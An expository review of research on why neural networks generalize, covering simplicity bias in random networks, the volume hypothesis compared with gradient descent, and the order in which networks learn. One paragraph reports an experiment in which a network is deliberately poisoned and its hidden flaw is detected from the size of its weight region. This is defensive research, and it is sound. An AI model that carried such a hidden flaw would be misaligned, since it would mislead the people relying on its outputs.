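$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

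where $r$ is the rank. This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes the frequencies of words in a language. The most common function takes up about 1% of weight settings, the second about half as many, and so on. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the choice of distribution for the weights made very little difference. If the law holds all the way down, the most and least common functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude.

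To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as its string of 128 answers and used a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. The method goes through the string from one end, cuts it into chunks that have not appeared before, and counts them. A repetitive string yields fewer, longer chunks than a patternless one. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure. The pattern was similar when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function, or by how often changing one input changes the answer.

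Random networks are far simpler than random functions, but the Zipf law implies that many of them aren't simple in absolute terms. By this formula, the $2^{64}$ most common functions account for about half of all weight settings, though they make up only one function in 18 quintillion. Fewer than $2^{64}$ functions have descriptions shorter than 64 bits in any language, so together they account for at most about half of the weight settings. At least about half of random networks therefore compute functions that need 64 bits or more to describe, which is half of the maximum.

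This calculation relies on extrapolation. In a sample of ten billion, we can estimate a function's probability reliably only if it turns up several times. By the same law, functions that turn up at least ten times account for only about a fifth of the draws, so the experiment doesn't directly test the rest of the curve.

The compression measure also misses some structure that networks learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues took some of their target functions from random networks, and a few of these had the highest possible Lempel–Ziv complexity. Networks still generalized on them better than chance, which they can't do on truly random functions, so these functions must have some regularity.

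Larger networks have too many possible functions for probabilities to be estimated by counting repeats. For a four-layer image network, Valle Pérez and colleagues looked only at how it sorted 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and used a mathematical approximation to estimate the probability of each way of sorting them. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different answer. Again, the more probable functions tended to be simpler. This is encouraging, but it is a correlation between proxies for probability and complexity, measured on a small set of images.

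### Varying the strength of the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability in random networks doesn't prove that simplicity bias is why trained networks generalize, since some other property of these networks could be responsible. The natural test is to change the bias and see whether generalization changes too, but the bias is hard to change in ReLU networks. Doubling all the inputs to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so the size of the weights hardly affects which kinds of function the networks compute.

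In the 2025 *Nature Communications* version of their study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues got around this by switching to tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Deep tanh networks have two regimes. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, two slightly different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, a small difference can flip a unit from one end of the S to the other, so the inputs become less alike. Researchers can therefore weaken the simplicity bias by drawing the weights from a wider bell curve.

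Mingard and colleagues used seven-input networks with ten layers of 40 units, and drew 100 million weight settings from each of several distributions with widths between 1 and 8. At width 1, the networks behaved much like ReLU networks, and every level of complexity had nearly the same total share of the samples. This is expected if the share of a function with complexity $K$ falls as $2^{-K}$ and exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions. At width 8, nearly all random networks computed complex functions.

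The network with width 8 still has a strong simplicity bias, but it is too weak to make any one of the simplest functions likely. The researchers estimate that these functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But there are more than $10^{38}$ possible functions, so the average one has a probability of only $3 \times 10^{-39}$, and each of the simplest ones turns up about once in 30 trillion draws.

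The researchers then trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 rows perfectly, starting from 1,000 different random settings. On simple targets, the width-1 networks made far fewer errors on the other 64 rows. They typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the width-8 networks learned functions more complex than the target. The gap in errors closed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. We would expect this pattern if simplicity bias were the cause, because a preference for simple functions helps only when the target is simple.

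In a related experiment, the researchers capped complexity and discarded any learned function above the cap. A learner that sampled uniformly from the remaining functions did best when the cap equaled the target's complexity, and its errors increased steadily as the cap was raised. Raising the cap barely affected the width-1 network because it already had little tendency to learn needlessly complex functions.

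Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of what trained networks would learn, using only random networks and the target. Their method is an application of Bayes' rule. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs has a chance of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$ of fitting $m$ training examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs survives about one time in a thousand, while one that is wrong on 1% survives about half the time. For each level of complexity $K$, they averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions they could find, and multiplied it by $P(K)$, the share of random networks at that level:

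$$P(K \mid \text{data}) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle .$$

The predictions matched the main features of what SGD found for both widths, three targets and a range of training-set sizes. Using one or fifty functions at each level instead of five changed little.

This is strong evidence that the bias in random networks carries over to small trained ones. However, the prediction covers only the complexity of the learned function, not which function a network will learn or where it will make mistakes. Making it also requires knowing the target on all 128 rows, and nobody has such complete knowledge for a task worth training a network on.

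Changing the width of the bell curve affects where gradient descent begins as well as how common each function is, because training starts from the random weights. Networks may retain traces of that starting point even after they fit the data perfectly, since *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) finds that fitting the training set does not imply forgetting the initial weights. These traces are less likely to explain the results because the Bayesian prediction succeeds without using the starting point of any particular run.

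For larger tasks, Mingard and colleagues could only check that the trends were similar. They trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Wider bell curves and more layers, both of which push tanh networks further into the chaotic regime, led to more errors on new images. For MNIST, random networks with the wider curve also had higher critical sample ratios. The advantage of the simpler networks shrank when 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels were replaced with random ones, which makes the target more complex.

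The researchers claim to address only why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. If so, studying random weights will miss much of what makes those models work.

### Which parts of a network produce the bias

The tanh experiments show that simplicity bias depends on design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which choices matter. Most of their random networks take two numbers and output one, so each network's function can be shown as a grayscale picture, with the inputs as coordinates and the output as brightness. They measured the pictures' complexity in three ways. The first breaks a picture into waves and finds their average frequency, so smooth pictures score low and finely detailed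 ones score high. The second does the same with polynomials, and the third uses Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

For ReLU networks, virtually every random draw had low complexity, at any depth and with weights of any size. Other components changed this:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Keeps it low at every depth and weight size |
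| Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Keep it low, with a slight rise for deeper networks and larger weights |
| Tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions | Raise it steeply in deeper networks or with larger weights |
| Layer normalization (rescales the activity in each layer to a standard average and spread) | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | Keep it near the lowest levels at any depth |
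| Gating (multiplies two internal signals together) | Raises it, especially in deeper networks |
| More units per layer | No effect |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between frequencies. With random weights, it produces images that look like television static. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is practically useless because fitting the training data provides no information about the points in between.

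They then tested whether the bias of random networks predicts what trained ones can learn. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to classify whether their sum, divided by $M$, left a remainder of at most $M/2$. For smaller values of $M$, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the task with $M = 10$, but with $M = 7$ or $4$ it could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers multiplied the signals going into each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for smaller $M$, as we would expect if the complexity a network is biased towards has to match that of the task. But networks with certain activation functions failed whatever the constant, so matching the complexity isn't enough.

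In another test, each image showed a digit next to a band of color, and during training both indicated the right answer. Networks biased toward low complexity learned to use the color, which is the simpler cue, while those biased toward intermediate complexity relied most on the digit. So a simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a shortcut instead of the rule that people want.

These results mean that neural networks are not always simple. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization became popular partly because they favor simple functions, although engineers usually justify them on numerical grounds. On this view, today's networks are simple because people spent decades keeping the designs that worked on real data.

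In transformers, attention raises complexity by multiplying internal signals, while layer normalization and residual connections keep it down. To see which effect is stronger, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens with GPT-2, an early language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs made them more compressible, and replacing them with tanh or sine made them less so, as in the small networks. This is evidence that the bias extends to the architecture of current language models, but 100 tokens generated from a single starting token show very little of the function such a model computes.

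### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg objects to how researchers interpret such findings. For any prediction method that gives each possible outcome some probability $P$, we can invent a code that describes that outcome in about $-\log_2 P$ bits. The outcomes the method favors are then simple by definition, because they have the shortest descriptions in this code. Every predictor therefore has a simplicity bias relative to some code, and saying that a network has one is uninformative unless we specify the code.

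The objection also applies to Kolmogorov complexity, because the constant that bounds the difference between two programming languages can be as large as we like if we choose the languages. A function of seven inputs takes only 128 bits to describe, so a suitable language can make almost any chosen one simple. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between the functions of random networks and a popular compression method is interesting and possibly significant. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat that method as a stand-in for one true measure of simplicity that is specially suited to making good predictions. He particularly criticizes Mingard and colleagues, who see a similarity between networks and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction based on algorithmic probability.

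The objection is correct, but it leaves most of the experimental results standing. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a compression method from 1976, not one designed to fit their network, and it could easily have failed to match the network's bias. Several unrelated measures gave similar results, which would be a strange coincidence if the match depended on a contrived language. Networks with random weights also concentrate on a tiny fraction of functions, which makes them far from typical among all functions. We can measure this concentration by counting how often each function occurs, without choosing a language.

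The objection does undermine the step from "simple for a network" to "simple" without qualification. In the remainder task, for example, a one-line program computes the answer for any $M$, and it hardly gets longer when $M$ goes from 10 to 4. All three versions are about equally simple by program length, yet the ReLU network could learn only one. Simplicity for the network is closer to smoothness, meaning that similar inputs tend to get the same answer. Smooth functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are not smooth. The shortest program that fits the training data will therefore sometimes be a wrong guide to the network's behaviour.

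### Small weights and short programs

For one kind of network, there is a much closer connection with program length. Engineers usually train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favors solutions with small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the smallest weights that can compute a function are a measure of its Kolmogorov complexity. Add up the $p$-th powers of the sizes of all the weights (weight decay usually corresponds to $p = 2$) and call the total $\|\theta\|_p^p$. If $\delta$ is the smallest non-zero size that a weight can have, then over all networks that compute $f$,

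$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

The proof works in both directions. A network with a small total has few non-zero weights, since each adds at least $\delta^p$ to it. We can describe a network with $k$ non-zero weights by listing their positions, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits each, plus a few bits for their values. This gives a program of about $k \log_2 k$ bits. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store any program in a network by choosing which entries of a large weight matrix are zero. The position of each non-zero entry encodes about $\log_2 K$ bits, and a small fixed circuit reads the program and runs it.

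The equivalence assumes that the network applies the same layers in a loop, with memory that can grow without limit, so that it can imitate any program. It also assumes that the weights have a fixed precision. The theorem describes only the smallest possible weights and does not establish whether gradient descent gets near them. It applies in the limit of very long programs, and convergence to that limit is slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix in Musat's construction would need about 375,000.

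Small weights wouldn't make such a network easy to predict, since the compressed program they hold could take any amount of time to run.

Musat also considers whether random weights in these looped networks would favor short programs, as the results for ordinary networks might suggest, and gives a partial negative answer. Suppose we draw the weights independently and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. If that number grows without limit, networks with small weights almost never occur. Some version of the second case might still favor short programs, but nobody has shown that it does. The evidence for simplicity bias in random networks therefore comes from ordinary networks that run for a fixed number of steps, and mostly from small ones.

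In those small networks, a simple target can take up so much of weight space that randomly drawn weights sometimes fit the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this may take only a few draws, so the networks found this way can be compared directly with those found by gradient descent.

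## Gradient descent compared with random sampling of networks that fit the data

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, but gradient descent may add a bias of its own. To test this, researchers compare trained networks with networks whose weights are drawn at random from the settings that fit the same training data. The more alike the two groups are, the more we can predict about trained networks from the training data and the parameter-function map alone.

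### Guess-and-check

The most direct way to pick a fitting network at random is guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats with new weights until a network gets every example right. The method never adjusts a network, so if the networks it finds generalize well, gradient descent can't be the reason.

Random guessing is quick when the target function is common among random networks. If each guess has a probability $p$ of computing the target, finding it takes $1/p$ guesses on average. The search may stop sooner, because other functions can also fit the training data. By the simplicity-bias bound, only simple functions can have a large $p$. In the seven-input network, the most common function has a $p$ of about 1%, so finding it takes about a hundred guesses on average.

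Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that $p$ also limits how badly the result can generalize. The search tries at most about $1/p$ functions, so it resembles a learner that chooses from a list of that length. Suppose $p$ is one in a million. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 175 random examples with probability $0.9^{175}$, or about one in a hundred million. Even if all million functions on the list were that bad, the chance that any of them fit would be only about 1%. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, so a target a thousand times rarer needs only about 66 more examples.

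The number of guesses grows much faster. If a network's answers to two-way questions were coin flips, it would fit 32 examples about once in four billion draws, and each further example would double the expected number of draws. Simplicity bias makes a fit more likely, but guess-and-check experiments have still used very small training sets.

### Early evidence that the two agree

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 training examples, far too many to sample random networks until one fits them all, so they used a Gaussian process as an approximation. The distribution of a random network's outputs approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider, and a computer can adjust a Gaussian process to fit the training data and then sample from it directly.

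In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each time as soon as the network fit the training data, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They also drew a million sets of labels for those images from the Gaussian process. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the trained networks and 90% of the random draws. The probabilities of each of these labellings under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other. On average, the trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong, slightly more than the 1.61% for the random draws.

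Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because any two methods that get 98% of the images right will give similar labels and tend to mislabel the same badly written digits. But there are 166,751 ways to label 100 images with at most three mistakes, so the fact that both methods favored the same few tens of labellings is still striking. The Gaussian process even matched SGD better than the neural tangent kernel did, though the kernel is a standard model of gradient descent, describing infinitely wide networks trained with infinitely small steps. The Gaussian process's labellings covered 97.7% of SGD's results, while the kernel's covered 65.8%.

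Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for film reviews, images of clothing and several variants of SGD. They conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason that networks generalize, and that the choice of training algorithm matters less. The weakness is that their approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and cannot be checked against real random draws on 10,000 examples.

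In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained real networks on small training sets using several methods that don't use gradients, including guess-and-check. Test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that weight settings that generalize well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data. Any search that doesn't avoid these settings will then probably find one.

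The hypothesis can't hold for every task, since no network generalizes from random labels. Pakman and colleagues therefore see it as a consequence of simplicity bias, which gives simple targets a lot of parameter space, rather than a separate explanation.

### The case against, from small training sets

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues started training from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero, so training practically stops. When the starting weights are scaled to the size of each layer, as engineers normally do, SGD keeps changing the network after it has fit the data and pushes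 the boundary between the classes away from the training examples.

In one experiment, Peleg and Hein used guess-and-check and SGD to produce 2,000 small networks each that correctly classified 16 training images of 0s and 7s. The guess-and-check networks got 82.8% of new images right, and the SGD networks got 83.6% with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD got 96.3%. Scaling doesn't help guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class the network chooses.

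They also ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had already found. These networks fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. In this setting, SGD tends to find a small subset of the networks that fit the data, and this subset is unusually accurate on new images.

Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate and either reduced SGD's accuracy or did not improve it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. Widening the layers improved SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check or to the chance that a random network fits the data, so the benefit of width in these experiments comes from SGD. The experiments covered only tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples.

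### Evidence from measuring volumes

Physicists have ways to measure regions of parameter space so small that random draws would never hit them. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network trained on a spiral dataset, a simple test problem. Most of the volume with zero training error had very high test accuracy.

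In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to several kinds of task, with training sets too large for guess-and-check. They treated the weights like particles in a simulated physical system and estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance that took up the most volume was generally as good as that of networks trained with SGD, or better. The 2026 journal version adds that this advantage is greater in narrower networks and, in one example, disappears once the network is wide enough.

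Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, suggest why a randomly sampled network that fits the data could generalize better than one trained by gradient descent. They study networks that fit their training data long before they generalize, and compare training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it sets as glass. Gradient-based methods lower the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in weights that fit the data but don't generalize.

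Trained networks can also be atypical in ways that matter even when they match typical networks on test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had learned modular arithmetic and made them memorize new, noisy data. Typical networks, sampled from the high-volume region, kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, dropped to about 75%.

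### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the evidence against the volume hypothesis came from smaller training sets than the evidence for it, and tested whether training set size explains the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with $N$ such weights has exactly $2^N$ settings, so measuring volume means counting settings.

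The experiments used three networks: a base network with 75,958 weights, a slightly deeper one with 76,282 and a wider one with 151,862. Each was trained on 30, 300 or 600 images to sort MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into ten classes, and its accuracy was measured on 10,000 test images.

Guess-and-check is useless here, since a random choice among ten classes fits 30 examples about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists Wang and Landau invented in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings that get $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples right. The algorithm estimates $g$ during a random walk through the settings:

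1. Start from any setting. Set every $g(A,Q)$ to 1 and the count of visits to each pair $(A,Q)$ to zero. Choose a factor $f$, initially about 2.718.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping between three and nine weights, and work out the new scores $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')$, or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk thus moves freely towards scores that seem rare and reluctantly towards scores that seem common.
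4. Multiply $g$ for the current pair of scores by $f$, and add one to its count of visits.
5. When the visits are spread nearly evenly across all the pairs, reset the counts to zero, replace $f$ with its square root, and carry on. Stop when $f$ is extremely close to 1.

If the estimates of $g$ were correct, the walk would spend the same time on every pair of scores. If one pair had a million times as many settings as another, the walk would spend a millionth as much time on each of its settings. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and every visit raises the estimate. The changes shrink along with $f$, so the estimates settle. Only the ratios between them are correct, but those are enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks that get every training example right.

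To make this feasible, the researchers looked only at networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point window around the most common value. They split each window among several walkers, which periodically swapped settings. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The table compares the most common accuracy of the random networks with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and by SGD on small batches. Each cell gives the percentages of test images that the random, gradient descent and SGD networks classified correctly, in that order.

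| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
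| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Random sampling does worse than both training methods in every cell. It trails gradient descent by 21 to 30 points with 30 examples, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. But it doesn't shrink steadily. On MNIST, gradient descent's lead in the deeper network grew from 8.3 points to 12.6 between 300 and 600 examples, and SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases.

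Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes it appear to close faster than it does, because two accurate methods cannot differ by much. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In all six cases, random sampling with 600 examples is less accurate than gradient descent with 300, so at 300 examples, switching to gradient descent improves accuracy more than doubling the data does.

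In these counts, the number of networks that fit the data falls steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more data. A trained network that scores ten points above the most common accuracy is therefore very rare among them.

It is unclear whether the size of the training set fully explains the earlier disagreement. With 600 examples, Pakman and colleagues still find SGD between 6.7 and 11.7 points ahead, whereas Yang and colleagues found that typical networks often did as well as SGD or better. The restriction to two weight values may matter. It changes both the space being measured and the training, because gradient descent can't move a weight a small step from −1 towards +1. Pakman and colleagues used the usual workaround, which is to adjust ordinary weights in the background and run the network on their signs. They leave networks with continuous weights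 to future work. Their networks are also millions of times smaller than the largest current models, and 600 images is a tiny training set by modern standards.

### Why typical fitting networks can generalize

Theoretical results give reason to expect randomly sampled networks to generalize if they fit enough training data. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved one such result for weights that can take only a limited number of values, and *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended it to continuous weights.

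Suppose that a small network with $w$ units per layer can compute the target, and we draw a larger network with $W$ units in each of $D$ layers. The larger network computes the target if $w$ of the units in each layer copy the small network and ignore all the others, with any extra layers passing the result along. This requires particular values only for the weights coming into those units, of which there are about $wWD$. The rest of the network's roughly $W^2D$ weights can be anything. If each weight has $q$ possible values, then

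$$p \ge q^{-wWD}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln(1/p) \le wWD \ln q.$$

For example, if $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$ and $w = 10$, the large network has about ten million weights, but only about 100,000 of them need the right values. By the argument about $1/p$, the number of training examples needed grows with the smaller number. The large network can therefore generalize even if the space of possible functions is enormous, as long as a small network can compute the target.

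With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area. Madhow and Wang therefore count approximate copies, in which every weight can vary a little without changing the output much. Small changes can build up from layer to layer, so in general their bound on the error rate is larger by a factor of the small network's depth.

They also allow some training labels to be wrong. A random network that fits the wrong labels can still be right almost everywhere else, because a few extra units can change the output only near the mislabelled examples. However, if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is roughly $W\epsilon$. For layers of 1,000 units, this bound guarantees nothing once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

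These guarantees apply only with far more data than the experiments used. In the example above, even with only two possible values per weight, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would require roughly 700,000 training examples. The theorems also don't compare random sampling with gradient descent, which could do better.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with random sampling for a simplified kind of network that multiplies several matrices together. They proved that random sampling generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent generalizes better than random sampling when the matrices are wide. They also proved that random sampling generalizes better as the number of matrices increases. Peleg and Hein found that random sampling got worse with depth in their image networks and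 that width had almost no effect, while in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues it usually improved slightly with width. It therefore seems unlikely that one simple rule about network shape can predict when random sampling is good enough.

### The probability of drawing a trained network

Comparing accuracies tests the volume hypothesis indirectly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure the relevant volumes in larger networks. They move a trained network's weights in many random directions, stopping in each direction when the predictions differ noticeably from the original ones. They then use the distances to estimate the size of the region of weights that behave like the trained network. The method is related to the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast such a region shrinks as the tolerance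 for differences in behavior decreases.

A few very long directions can account for nearly all of the volume, and random directions almost always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to measuring a pancake along random lines from its centre. In a large network, the simple estimate is so likely to miss volume that it is probably too small by a factor with millions of zeros. They improve it by favoring flatter directions, which they identify using the training algorithm's existing records of how strongly the loss depends on each weight.

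Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, would produce nearly the same predictions as the trained model about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ draws. This probability corresponds to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is longer than a file that stores each weight in 32 bits. Either the estimate of the probability is still much too low, or training has moved the weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

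A trained network can have a tiny probability under the volume hypothesis because the other networks that fit the data could be even rarer, so the useful comparison is between networks that fit equally well. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights, and "poisoned" one by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse, and by the end of training the region around it was smaller. The researchers could detect this difference in size using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike. They could therefore detect a hidden flaw without running the network on the inputs that revealed it, although they needed a normal network for comparison.

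This result agrees with the volume hypothesis but does not establish it. Scherlis and Belrose think its strongest form, in which training reaches each set of fitting weights exactly as often as random sampling would, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker form, in which the chance of ending up in a region of low loss is proportional to its size, but gradient descent is more likely to reach some weights within the region than others. They suggest that a proper test would measure how many starting points lead to each behaviour after training, not just how many weight settings produce it.

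## What gradient descent learns first and where it ends up

Random sampling produces a network in one draw, but gradient descent passes through thousands of intermediate networks. Researchers can stop training at any point and test what the network has learned. They usually find that networks learn simple functions first and more complex ones later. This order may help explain why trained networks generalize, but the final network could still be complex.

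### Simple functions first

A linear classifier for images multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number, adds up the results, and answers according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested how much of a network's early success such a classifier can explain. They trained networks on two-way questions, such as whether a CIFAR-10 photograph belongs to the first five of the ten classes or the last five. At each stage they measured $I(F;Y)$, the number of bits that the network's answers $F$ provide about the correct answers $Y$. They then measured $I(F;Y \mid L)$, the bits that $F$ still provides to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answers $L$. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains:

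$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

The linear classifier explained most of the network's performance until the network became as accurate as the classifier. On the CIFAR-10 task, it explained 80% at the end of this phase, while a random classifier of the same accuracy explained 31%. For this task the researchers picked the linear classifier that best matched the network, which makes the comparison look somewhat better. The explained part then levelled off and didn't shrink, even when training continued until the network fit every training example, so the network seems to add to its first solution instead of replacing it.

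The researchers repeated the test with an 18-layer network, replacing the linear classifier with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network explained nearly all of the large network's performance for a while and then levelled off, though the phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the early network need not be linear, since its decision boundary may be very complicated even while its answers on real images agree with those of a linear classifier.

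Simplicity can also mean low frequency, where the output changes slowly as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. One reason they give is that a rapidly changing function needs large weights, and training enlarges the weights only gradually. When they nudged the trained weights in random directions, the fast waves disappeared first. This suggests that fast-changing functions occupy little of weight space, which is consistent with the results on random ReLU networks.

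Another experiment added a wave to the target values for a two-digit MNIST task. When the wave had a high frequency, the network first learned to distinguish the digits and performed nearly as well as usual. It then learned the wave too, and its performance on clean data got worse.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) shows that networks learn to use lower-order statistics, which it treats as simpler, before higher-order ones. First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels at once.

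A function can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. For example, the remainder tasks that ReLU networks failed to learn have short programs, but their answers change rapidly as the input changes. Conversely, Nakkiran and colleagues count a linear classifier as simple, but one for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights. If the weights follow no pattern, describing them to ten bits each takes about 31,000 bits. Frequency also depends on where the data lie. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a winding curve, because a function that oscillates quickly along the curve may vary slowly across the surrounding space.

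Sometimes a longer formula is easier to learn than a shorter one. Suppose the inputs are $d$ variables, each +1 or −1, and the two formulas are $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The longer formula introduces its variables one at a time, so a network that has found $x_1$ can use it to find $x_2$. With the shorter formula, the network has to find all three at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's "leap" as roughly the largest number of variables a learner must find at once, which is three for the shorter formula and one for the longer. They conjecture that training time grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, and prove a version of this for some two-layer networks. With a thousand variables, that would be on the order of a billion steps for the shorter formula and a million for the longer.

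### Why learning comes in stages

A network with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show why gradient descent learns some things long before others. The network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so it computes $wx$ with $w = ab$, and we want it to learn $w = s$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both start out tiny, both move very slowly at first. For $a = b$ and very small steps, $w$ follows

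$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w).$$

The gradient is zero at $a = b = 0$, but this point is not a minimum. The loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, which makes the point a saddle. Near it, $w$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s$, so the weights leave the saddle sooner when the pattern is stronger (when $s$ is larger).

Suppose a network has to learn two such patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, and $w$ starts at 0.001 for both. By the time it has learned 99% of the stronger pattern, it has learned only about 2% of the weaker one. The loss drops, stays almost flat while the second pattern slowly grows, and then drops again.

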